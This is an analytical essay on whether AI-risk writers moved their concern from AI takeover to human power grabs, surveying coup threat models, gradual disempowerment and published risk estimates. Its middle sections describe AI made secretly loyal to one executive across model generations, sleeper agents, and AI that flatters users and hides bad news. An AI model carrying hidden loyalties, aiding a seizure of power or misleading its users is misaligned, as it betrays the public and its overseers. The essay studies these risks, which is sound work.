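Critics can accept that the idea is old but reply that hardly anyone acted on it. Anyone who searches twenty years of writing for passages about AI and dictatorship will find the pages that mention it and overlook the much larger number that don't. Old texts can therefore prove that an idea was in circulation, but they are a poor guide to how much weight people gave it. Surveys, such as one from 2021 that asked researchers about several risk scenarios, are a better guide.

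Definitions are especially weak evidence, because a writer can easily include dictatorship in a definition without committing anyone to work on it. *Existential risk*, a wiki entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on a forum for alignment researchers, gives "human extinction or permanent global totalitarianism" as examples.

Careers advice is more revealing, because readers may spend years acting on it. In December 2024, the 80,000 Hours profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rated the problem "Sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities. The profile accepted that advanced AI might make a permanent regime possible. But it said that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then suppress foreign competition, resistance at home and political change, and that no totalitarian state had come close. 80,000 Hours also knew of fewer good opportunities to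 work on the problem. Its 2025 profile rated extreme power concentration higher. The two profiles cover slightly different dangers, since a few people could hold extreme power without running a totalitarian state, but the higher rating supports the critics' view that power concentration became a priority late.

Some insiders had complained about this neglect well before then. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people working on alignment overlooked power, or at least did not see it clearly. He thought the future would depend mainly on people skilled at shifting the balance of power, and that the alignment community was doing badly by comparison. He suggested this was because members treated competition between groups as a distraction from alignment, and because a well-known essay had taught them that politics spoils clear thinking. He also thought they were afraid of being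 manipulated and found it hard to think about questions on which their friends and colleagues disagreed.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied that Critch had conflated two kinds of thinking. The first is about how conflict stops people from getting things they all want. The race that worried Amodei is an example, since every company might prefer to be careful but feel unable to slow down alone. The second is about who gains power from an action and who ought to have it. Christiano said that alignment researchers did an unusual amount of the first and unusually little of the second, and that most of Critch's explanations applied only to the second. At least one other commenter said this matched much of their own view.

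Christiano rejected the complaint that the field ignored conflict, but he conceded that it avoided questions about who should hold power. A warning about AI-enabled coups is hard to separate from those questions. Almost everyone would like to prevent a dictatorship, so preventing one is partly a shared problem of the kind Christiano said the field did discuss. But somebody has to decide which president, company or country is the likely dictator, and colleagues will disagree about that.

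He also defended avoiding the subject. In his experience, arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did, and outside the community there was strong social pressure to turn every discussion of alignment into one about power. He was happy for others to work on the balance of power, but he wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need a lot of investment. Researchers who shared his view had a reason to say little about dictators in 2021 even if they thought the danger was large. If they began to talk about it later, they may have changed their estimate of the danger, or only their view of whether it was wise to bring it up.

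## The case for power concentration made since 2023

The arguments about power that Christiano wanted to keep apart from alignment research became a separate subject in the first half of 2025. In January six researchers published *Gradual Disempowerment*. In April the research institute Forethought released a report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and 80,000 Hours published Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration. In June 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a profile on AI-enabled power grabs "near the top of our list". The list reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2026) the following January ranked power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Hilton's earlier AI profile for 80,000 Hours had concentrated on power-seeking AI as "the biggest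 issue".

These dates fit the charge only loosely. The main documents appeared more than two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a long delay if well-behaved chatbots prompted pessimists to switch to a new danger. 80,000 Hours linked the change to the possibility that human-level AI would arrive soon.

Few people were involved in making this case, and Hadshar worked on both of the April documents, so they are not independent signs of a trend. Davidson had studied how fast AI might improve and turned to coups "more recently", according to the introduction to AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview with him. A critic looking for people who changed the subject can point to Davidson, but we need to know what he now thinks of the old danger.

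### Losing influence without a coup

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want partly because people can vote and boycott, but more because these systems cannot run without people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and the customer can pay for it because they have a job too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

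States depend on people in a similar way. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate its citizens and avoid provoking them too far. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. It predicts that AI will put ordinary countries in that position, as automated companies supply the revenue and machines do the policing.

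Nobody has to intend this result, because countries face the same competitive pressure to automate as firms do. Obvious remedies, such as taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, may only shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on it when it no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say over where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities, and humanity may die out.

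*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, describes them as a new class of story about AI catastrophe. Kulveit and his co-authors presented their ideas as less new. They quoted Bostrom's 2002 paper on how evolution might slowly erode humanity's core values, and Christiano's 2019 warning of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". They also noted that debate about AI and the economy already tended to focus on a small group of humans gaining power, and cited a 2018 chapter by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Their addition was that this small group might lose control as well.

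Davidson doubts that last step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people will still own the capital after wages disappear. AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax any money that AI systems somehow earn for themselves. People with money will also decide which films and ideas sell. The dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose everything, and they would be few enough to agree on a way out. Davidson finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless unless the AI was misaligned.

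Davidson expects gradual disempowerment to stop at a small elite that still has control, which would be a slower form of power concentration. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about those two dangers rather than an important separate one.

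His point about capital is strong as long as owners can keep what they own. Kulveit and his co-authors cite Beren Millidge's argument that they may not. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a very good position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, though, so the example suggests that everybody could be disempowered only if the newcomers who overtake today's owners are AI systems acting for themselves or for nobody.

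Davidson also built the strongest version of the argument he could, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies whose products do not seek power but flatter their users a little and play down bad news. Customers prefer these products, people who want honest AI come to look like cranks, and a growing share of the economy goes to activities that no human values. This scenario depends on AI staying somewhat misaligned for years. Davidson suspects this would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime and would either make real progress or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

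### Taking over a country with few accomplices

The Forethought report is about people who do want power. Davidson summarised it in *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the LessWrong forum. He and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

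The argument begins with the soldiers and officials whom every ruler has needed until now. Armies will probably be cautious about replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons, but an army that fears its rivals may rush. Even without robot soldiers, a ruler could tighten control by using loyal AI in government offices to watch opponents, censor them and produce propaganda. After a coup, strikes would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup. Dictators usually have to keep such allies happy, so one who didn't need them would be unusually secure.

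Cheap labour helps a plotter only if it is loyal, and the report describes two ways to make it so. A head of state could openly press for military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law. Or someone could build in a secret loyalty. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has already replaced most of the researchers with AI that answers to nobody else, and tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the army buys one of the descendants. The chief executive is the only human who needs to know. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goal until they get a chance to act on it, though hiding a loyalty from an army's testers through several generations would be much harder.

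The plotters would also want better AI than anyone who might stop them. Only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, and if AI takes over AI research, the leading organisation may pull further ahead. Its executives could keep the best model to themselves and say they were protecting it from spies. A handful of people might then have millions of AIs working for them as expert planners and hackers. They would not need to defeat the whole army, since past plotters have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

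Davidson ends with a fictional scenario. In 2030, the US government merges all advanced AI development into one project led by Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He fears the Pentagon will misuse his work, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The army's drones and tanks soon run on those systems. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

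The scenario shows how the parts fit together, but several things have to go wrong: the government has to put one person in charge of everything, outside testers have to miss the hidden loyalty, and the army has to rely on a single supplier. The paper recommends audits, secure computer systems and shared access to AI partly because each would block a step in the scenario. The scenario gives no reason to think that every step will happen, so it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the risk by much.

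Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours covers more than coups. She defines the danger as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. One successful coup would not achieve that, since no single government has so much power today, so she adds wealth and confusion as causes. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might earn trillions of dollars a year and, if it kept growing faster than everyone else, end up richer than the rest of the world combined. People might also rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the company that built them.

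In her own scenario, a company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner could seize control outright but don't need to.

This breadth makes the worry harder to test. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar told Effective Altruism Forum readers not to take the profile as a consensus view. Some researchers who worry about power concentration expect a company's chief executive to take over the world, others expect a head of state to do it, and others think the main danger comes from processes in which nobody aims for power. If rivals kept pace with the leading AI company for ten years, the first group should become much less worried, while the last might hardly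 change their minds. A critic would be right to ask any pessimist who mentions power concentration which of these dangers they mean.

### What the new case shares with the old one

Davidson thinks AI takeover and AI-enabled coups have "pretty similar threat models". In both, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power. A misaligned AI keeps that power for itself in a takeover, while in a coup the power goes to a small group that controls the AI.

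A rogue AI, like a dictator, would need someone to guard the data centres and keep the power stations running, and people might refuse. Automation would solve this problem for either of them. The table lists what each danger requires.

| Premise | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms experts at important work | Yes | Yes | Yes, in time |
| AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials | Makes it much easier | Yes | Yes |
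| One project gets far ahead | In the sudden version | If a company's leaders seize power; less so for a head of state | No |
| AI has goals its makers did not intend | Yes | No | Kulveit and co-authors say no; Davidson thinks it probably must, at least mildly |
| Someone sets out to seize power | An AI system | A person or small group | Nobody |

The argument that AI could enable a coup replaces the misaligned goals in the older case for AI risk with an ambitious human. It keeps most of the other premises, including those that many sceptics find hardest to accept, such as that AI could become good enough to replace an army. Someone who thinks AI will remain a fairly ordinary technology therefore has no more reason to fear the coup Davidson describes than the superintelligence Bostrom describes.

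An example with invented numbers can show which kinds of evidence matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one project gets far ahead of all the others, and that neither an AI takeover nor a human power grab can happen otherwise. If a project gets ahead, its AI takes over in 30% of cases, and in 20% of the remaining cases its leaders use the AI to seize power. The overall chance is then 12% for an AI takeover and 5.6% for a human power grab.

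If we learn that competitors usually catch up, so that the chance of a runaway leader is only 10%, the chance of AI takeover falls to 3% and the chance of a human power grab to 1.4%. If instead we learn that AI is easier to align, and takes over in only 10% of the runaway cases, the chance of takeover falls to 4% but the chance of a power grab rises to 7.2%. A pessimist can therefore respond to good news about alignment by pointing to power concentration, but that response is weak against good news about competition, the kind Sacks announced in 2025. Hadshar also counts rivals catching up as evidence against the worry about power concentration.

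A president who wants to stay in office illegally doesn't need one AI company to dominate the others, because five equally good companies could each sell the army obedient drones. The Forethought report treats the risk as significant if either one project is far ahead or the armed forces adopt fully autonomous systems. Competition between companies does little to prevent the second, so someone who mainly fears a head of state can accept everything Sacks said and still be worried. Competition also doesn't rule out some AI takeover scenarios, since several companies might build misaligned systems at once.

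The charge of moving the goalposts fits gradual disempowerment better. Gradual disempowerment requires no sudden leap in ability and no dominant project, and competition makes it worse. "Gradual Disempowerment" says it could happen while each AI system does what its operator asks. If a pessimist gave up on sudden takeover and adopted this worry instead, nearly all the evidence against the original prediction would no longer count against their view.

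But there are ways to test the argument. Kulveit and his co-authors propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. If AI were doing much of the world's work and labour's share were still near 60%, that would seriously weaken their argument. Critch, who had complained in 2021 that alignment researchers overlooked power, made a riskier prediction in 2024. He forecast an "additional 50% chance", on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that chance between 2030 and 2040.

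### Whether the new worry replaced the old one

80,000 Hours kept power-seeking AI as a top concern after publishing its profile on power concentration. Its podcast released a narration of its article on power-seeking AI in April 2026, a year after that profile first appeared. In July its website menu still listed power-seeking AI first and extreme power concentration second, with gradual disempowerment further down under "emerging priorities". *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* introduces a newer article that still rates the danger "highest priority" and says experiments have provided some support for it, "though it’s far from definitive".

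Power concentration looks like a second worry added to the first, AI takeover. But 80,000 Hours ranks problems partly by how much good an extra person could do, so takeover could have stayed at the top even as the staff came to think it less likely. The gap between the two dangers has narrowed. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* lists loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power together as examples of the highest-ranked risks.

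Davidson put the two closer still, calling AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Importance here depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and he had previously argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI doing so. He added that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, the case for working on it would be strong because so few people do, which someone could accept without becoming any less afraid of AI.

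The replies to his post show that his readers still took the risk of AI takeover seriously. One reader objected that a coup might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. On those assumptions, anyone who put the risk of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a coup.

Another commenter answered that a coup would not provide much protection against AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not ask many humans to watch over it, since most humans would oppose them. This would give a misaligned AI about as good an opportunity to take over as it could get. If the AI handed power back to the plotters anyway, alignment was probably already going well, and there was little risk of AI takeover for the coup to prevent. Davidson agreed that people should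 be very cautious about any measure that made coups less likely but AI takeover more likely. The exchange suggests that the participants had not stopped believing in AI takeover.

AI takeover and power concentration also call for conflicting policies. Hadshar acknowledges that a single AI developer would have less reason to neglect safety because it would have no competitors, which might make AI takeover less likely. But it would also give a few people enormous power. Spreading AI development among more companies would disperse that power, but the added competition might make takeover more likely. Power concentration is therefore an inconvenient argument for someone who only wants a new reason to slow AI down, because an obvious response to it is to help more companies build advanced AI.

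Still, one sentence in Davidson's post supports the critics. He wrote that if takeover risk won't persuade the world to slow AI development, perhaps because "there’s isn’t strong evidence for misalignment", then arguing for a slowdown because of the risk of coups "might be more convincing and achieve many of the same goals". This keeps the same demand but changes the reason to suit the audience, which is what Ng suspects the pessimists of doing.

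Davidson said this in public, alongside his reasons for thinking the risk of coups was real, and he mentioned that the evidence for misalignment might be weak. That is not moving the goalposts as defined here. But a politician who heard the argument from a campaigner following this advice might hear only about coups, and never learn that the campaigner had chosen the subject because warnings about AI takeover had failed to persuade people.

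### Nielsen's argument about power itself

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks pessimists were wrong to make so much of rogue AI in the first place. In *ASI existential risk*, an April talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argued that the basic danger is the power such machines would confer, whether people or the machines themselves used it. Many people are used to controlling their technology and find a machine revolt implausible, so they reject the whole idea that AI could be catastrophic. Nielsen's example is Pinker, who was irritated by one well-known rogue-AI story despite being otherwise quite sympathetic to concerns about existential risk.

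In Nielsen's main illustration, the threat comes from a person rather than a rogue AI. A member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and according to one historian, the Japanese police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people. A well-aligned AI would refuse the request, but Nielsen doubts that every AI will be well aligned. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained a freely available model for only a few hundred dollars so that it gave much more help with making pandemic agents.

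This is a different danger from power concentration, and in one respect the opposite, because Nielsen mostly fears that too many people will be able to destroy the world. Davidson fears that a small group will be able to run it. They agree that making AI obedient would not be enough.

There is some reason to call Nielsen's move a retreat, because almost no discovery about how AI systems behave could disprove the claim that great power is dangerous whoever holds it. He admits that the arguments on both sides still rest on toy models, and he expects his disagreement with one sceptical friend to be settled only when superintelligence arrives.

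Nielsen's record suggests the opposite. He says his central point is "not new" and draws on Bostrom's 2019 paper about whether some future invention, cheap or expensive, might ruin civilisation. Nielsen considers the more extreme case where the invention is cheap and easy to make. He had written about such "recipes for ruin" in 2023. When people took him to mean that rogue AI would not happen, he replied that he was "emphatically" not saying that.

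Alignment techniques helped turn a rude and erratic chatbot into ChatGPT, whose success brought a flood of money into the race for superintelligence. Nielsen therefore believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a conclusion most of his allies would dislike. Someone making up an excuse to rescue the pessimists would be unlikely to accuse so many of them of adding to the danger.

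Nielsen's talk, then, is a clearer statement of a view he already held. But his argument doesn't require an AI takeover, because there can be reason for alarm even if no machine ever rebels. A writer who had based their whole case on rebellion and adopted Nielsen's argument today should tell readers how likely rebellion now seems.

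## Published probabilities and surveys

Proving that someone moved probability from AI takeover to power concentration would require two dated estimates from the same person, each giving separate probabilities for the two dangers. Hardly anyone has published even one such estimate. The available evidence consists of claims by the most pessimistic writers, a handful of individual estimates, and surveys that asked different people different questions. None of it clearly shows anyone making that shift, but it does show that many people who work on AI risk now want more effort to go into preventing human power grabs.

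### Those who call takeover almost certain

Writers who had called AI takeover almost certain had the most to lose if that prediction was failing. Yudkowsky and Soares were still warning of takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT. They argue that AI companies train a system until it performs well rather than choosing its goals directly, and that nobody can yet make sure it ends up with the goals the companies intended. They conclude that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, including the people who built it.

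Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone can give at most a 5% chance to its owners using it to rule the world, however much they distrust those owners. To make that outcome their main worry, they would have to lower the 95% drastically, and their readers would notice.

An imagined conversation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, explains why this group worries so little about such tyrants. One speaker fears that Elon Musk will build a superintelligence and rule the world forever. The other asks how the machine would know what Musk wanted. If he told it to terraform Mars and it took him literally, it might use up the Earth for materials. If it followed his intentions, it would have to guess how many redwoods he would sacrifice to reach Mars a few months sooner, and whether he wanted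 it to obey him when he was drunk. It could also steer him towards wanting things that were easy to provide.

An AI that got all this right would have to care about the kind of person Musk hoped to be. The second speaker thinks building one would be about as hard as building an AI that cared about everyone, and that a would-be ruler who tried would almost certainly die with the rest of us. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2004, with Dennis as the example instead of a real billionaire. The speaker still takes human tyranny seriously. He accepts that AI already helps governments watch and censor people, and he says that if researchers solve alignment, somebody will have to decide whose values the AI serves.

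The argument is much weaker when applied to a dictator with modest aims. As one reader replied, a lasting tyranny requires less capable AI than human extinction does. A president who wants drones to control the streets doesn't need them to understand his deepest wishes, and he could stage a coup years before anyone built a superintelligence. So the most pessimistic writers may be underrating power concentration, whereas the accusation is that they have shifted their argument towards it. Barnett and colleagues complain instead that the pessimists' position has stayed the same, and think no evidence could change it.

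### The extinction debate of September 2026

Less extreme pessimists were freer to change their emphasis, and many of them spoke up around the same time in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him. According to Axios (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

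Other researchers gave figures as high or higher. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down.

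These estimates are useful here because they are specifically about extinction. Many p(doom) estimates could implicitly include the risk of dictatorship, since permanent tyranny is a kind of doom. Extinction estimates are less likely to include it, because a dictator normally wants people to rule. People might still cause extinction by using AI to make a virus, so the figures don't measure only the risk of AI takeover. But Hubinger's remark about superintelligence shows that he had loss of control in mind.

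In September 2026 several pessimists said publicly, under their own names, that AI might kill everyone, while working for companies that the statement embarrassed. If pessimists had retreated from the takeover prediction because it was failing, we would expect them to avoid saying this. Such warnings had also continued in the years before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth prominent departure or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. In July, over 1,100 employees of those companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

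Coxon's announcement reached a much larger audience than earlier posts like it. It had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that people were more willing to listen because they had turned against data centres, and that once a belief is visibly popular, others adopt it without weighing the evidence. The 100 million views are therefore no reason to think Coxon was right, but they make it hard to argue that the extinction warning had been beaten back.

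Hubinger, Nanda, Irving and Williams did not write the main documents on power concentration, and their September statements came without earlier figures for comparison. Hubinger's 2026 statement shows that he still thought extinction quite likely, but not whether he had become more or less worried, since he might have said 30% three years earlier.

### Paul Christiano's breakdown

The best published breakdown comes from Christiano, the alignment researcher who told Critch in 2021 that he wanted to keep alignment separate from arguments about power. In April 2023 he listed his probabilities for several bad outcomes, most of them within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces these probabilities.

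| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| All irreversibly bad futures | 46% |

The figure for takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do. Christiano thought most people would die in about half of these cases. The final 15% in the total covers any other way of spoiling the future during a period of very fast change. His examples were people driving themselves crazy, making unwise commitments, and creating a permanent dystopia.

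Five months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, was already attributing more than half of his total risk estimate to something other than AI takeover. Power concentration accounts for only part of that, since the 15% that includes the dystopia also covers other disasters. But his total included non-takeover dangers from the start, which counts against the accusation that he discovered them later to keep it up.

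Christiano's figures also show how easily a reader can mistake a change of definition for a change of mind. In a podcast interview at about the same time, he spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) reported the remark in an article that opened with a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario". The 50-50 was close to his 46% for irreversible disasters of every kind, but someone who read the article and later saw his 22% for takeover might conclude that he had cut his takeover estimate by more than half. One of Christiano's own readers told him about making the opposite mistake and thinking his figure was closer to 20% than 50%.

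Christiano warned that he might give 33% one day and 66% another without learning anything new, and asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. If he published a new breakdown with takeover at 15%, that alone would be weak evidence that his view had changed. Stronger evidence would be a much larger change in the number or an explanation from him.

Christiano has not published new numbers, but he has said more about takeover. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios also reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that he thinks most people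 could then die.

He sounded less sure in 2023. In replies to readers, he said he had very little idea how serious the problem of takeover would be, and that nobody had persuaded him it would happen by default. He guessed that AI systems would take over about half the time if people made no effort to prevent it. The two statements aren't directly comparable, because "no effort" and "without more robust alignment" are different conditions, and a superintelligence is more dangerous than the first AI that can replace human workers. If his view has changed, though, he seems to have become more worried about takeover.

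His new job might also have affected what he said. One commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* thought he had written more mildly because he was a director, and another agreed that he had softened his writing. They were guessing, but a director of OpenAI has obvious reasons not to exaggerate the danger of its products.

### Has anyone's total fallen?

An honest person who came to think AI takeover was less likely, and learned nothing new about human power grabs, would report a lower total probability of disaster. Few of the best-known pessimists have given figures often enough for us to check whether their totals fell, and those figures mostly don't separate takeover from other disasters.

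Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton then put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%. Alexander reports that he gave a 10% to 50% chance of AI destroying humanity that same year. Three years later, Axios was still citing 10% to 20%, but as the chance of extinction. Hinton's estimate may have stayed the same, or journalists may just be repeating an old one. The sources also disagree about what he was estimating, and a catastrophe is much more likely than extinction if it includes less severe outcomes.

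Amodei's figures have not fallen either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ...". In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance, the top of that range, of things going "really, really badly". Both descriptions, however, are broad enough to cover a war, a plague, a dictatorship or an AI takeover. The same paper quotes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, as saying in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

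The records of Hinton and Amodei neither support the charge nor refute it. Amodei gives a single number for every kind of disaster, so readers can't tell whether he moved probability from takeover to human tyranny or changed nothing. A critic could fairly say that someone protecting a conclusion would also report an unchanging total. The clearest sign of honest updating would be a lower total announced after good news about alignment, and neither record includes one. Whether there was enough good news to require it is a separate question.

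One commenter who did give separate figures seems closer to the person the critics have in mind. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, this commenter gave a probability of about 40% to "something in the ballpark of gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy". The commenter gave 20% to AI that schemes against its makers, and guessed that, after precautions, the overall chance of this leading to a direct takeover was about 10%. These figures make the newer worries about four times as likely as the older worry of direct takeover.

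The commenter did not give an earlier estimate, so we don't know whether the 40% used to be lower or the 10% used to be higher. But the reasons for the 40% were about the danger itself and don't depend on good or bad news about alignment. Companies keep building AI that their own leaders think might be catastrophic, because they expect someone else to build it if they stop. Governments have not done enough about climate change despite decades of clear scientific advice. People may also come to love AI that slowly shapes their views, and notice the harm only when they can no longer resist it.

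The larger number also has an advantage in this comparison because it covers three outcomes. One of them, the loss of democracy, has happened in many countries that later recovered. A direct AI takeover is far more specific and would probably be permanent. Someone who gives the group of three a 40% chance and a direct AI takeover a 10% chance might still expect more harm from the takeover.

### What people who work on AI risk say in surveys

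Surveys cover more people than the published estimates do, and one was early enough to serve as a baseline. In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. Seventy-five answered.

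The survey described five scenarios. In the first, called "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, people accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these systems eventually push humans aside. In the third, people lose influence more slowly to AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other two are a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

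The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Misuse therefore received about the same probability as sudden takeover, which had dominated the field's writing. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Some of the "other scenarios" were variations on these three, so the share for misaligned AI was probably somewhat higher.

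The tenth that researchers gave to misuse in 2020 doesn't measure how much they worried about dictators. The authors defined misuse as any deliberate use of AI that causes an existential catastrophe, outside the kind of war they had already described, so it could include terrorists as well as power-hungry presidents. Researchers also gave these shares on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, so one who put its chance at 40% and another who put it at 4% could have given identical answers.

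The averages hide a lot of disagreement. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while almost everybody gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents also rated their confidence from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die), and the median was 2.

In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This was a large shift among the same people, though they acknowledged it only when surveyed. It happened before any chatbot had impressed the public with its good behaviour, and it fits what Adamczewski saw in the arguments of 2019.

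The surveyed researchers may have moved only from one kind of AI takeover to another. The scenario with many influence-seeking AIs ends with humans extinct or permanently powerless, and someone who no longer expected a sudden takeover could still have feared it. Clarke and colleagues add that people may have lowered their probability of a sudden takeover because they now expected another disaster to come first, without finding a sudden takeover less plausible. The survey shows that researchers changed their minds about the best-known scenario, but not that they shifted its probability to human dictatorship.

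Nobody seems to have repeated this survey with the same people. The closest equivalent is a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, in February 2026. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and nine of them gave 70% or more. They still seem to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but they weren't asked who or what would disempower humanity.

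Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing human takeovers with AI. For preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, very slightly in favour of fewer resources. This surprised the organisers, given the audience. The lean towards fewer resources came almost entirely from people who did not expect artificial general intelligence until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

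That pattern doesn't fit easily with a simple story of retreat. People who expect AGI soon are presumably the most impressed by recent systems, and if those systems had convinced them that AI is safely obedient, they should have been the first to move money away from takeover. Another explanation is that people who expect AGI later think other researchers have more time to solve alignment. With only 59 answers, we shouldn't put much weight on either explanation.

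One attendee wanted more work on human takeovers partly because the threat was "potentially more legible to politicians and the public". The attendee also called the threat important, but the first reason fits Ng's argument. A commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, asked them to read essays, some of which argued for more work on human takeovers, and then reported that they agreed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that many would already have thought about these questions.

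William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, ran a smaller poll at the same summit. He asked 16 people to imagine assigning a highly capable person to any of nine subjects, and to rank the subjects by priority. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second, and the risk of engineered or natural pandemics fifth. He posted the results in May under Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), as evidence that priorities were indeed shifting.

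This is the most striking result in the critics' favour, but it is very fragile. MacAskill warned that 16 was a tiny sample and that the people who filled in the form probably weren't typical. Two or three different answers might have reversed the top two places. More importantly, respondents were judging where one more person would do the most good, not which danger was more likely.

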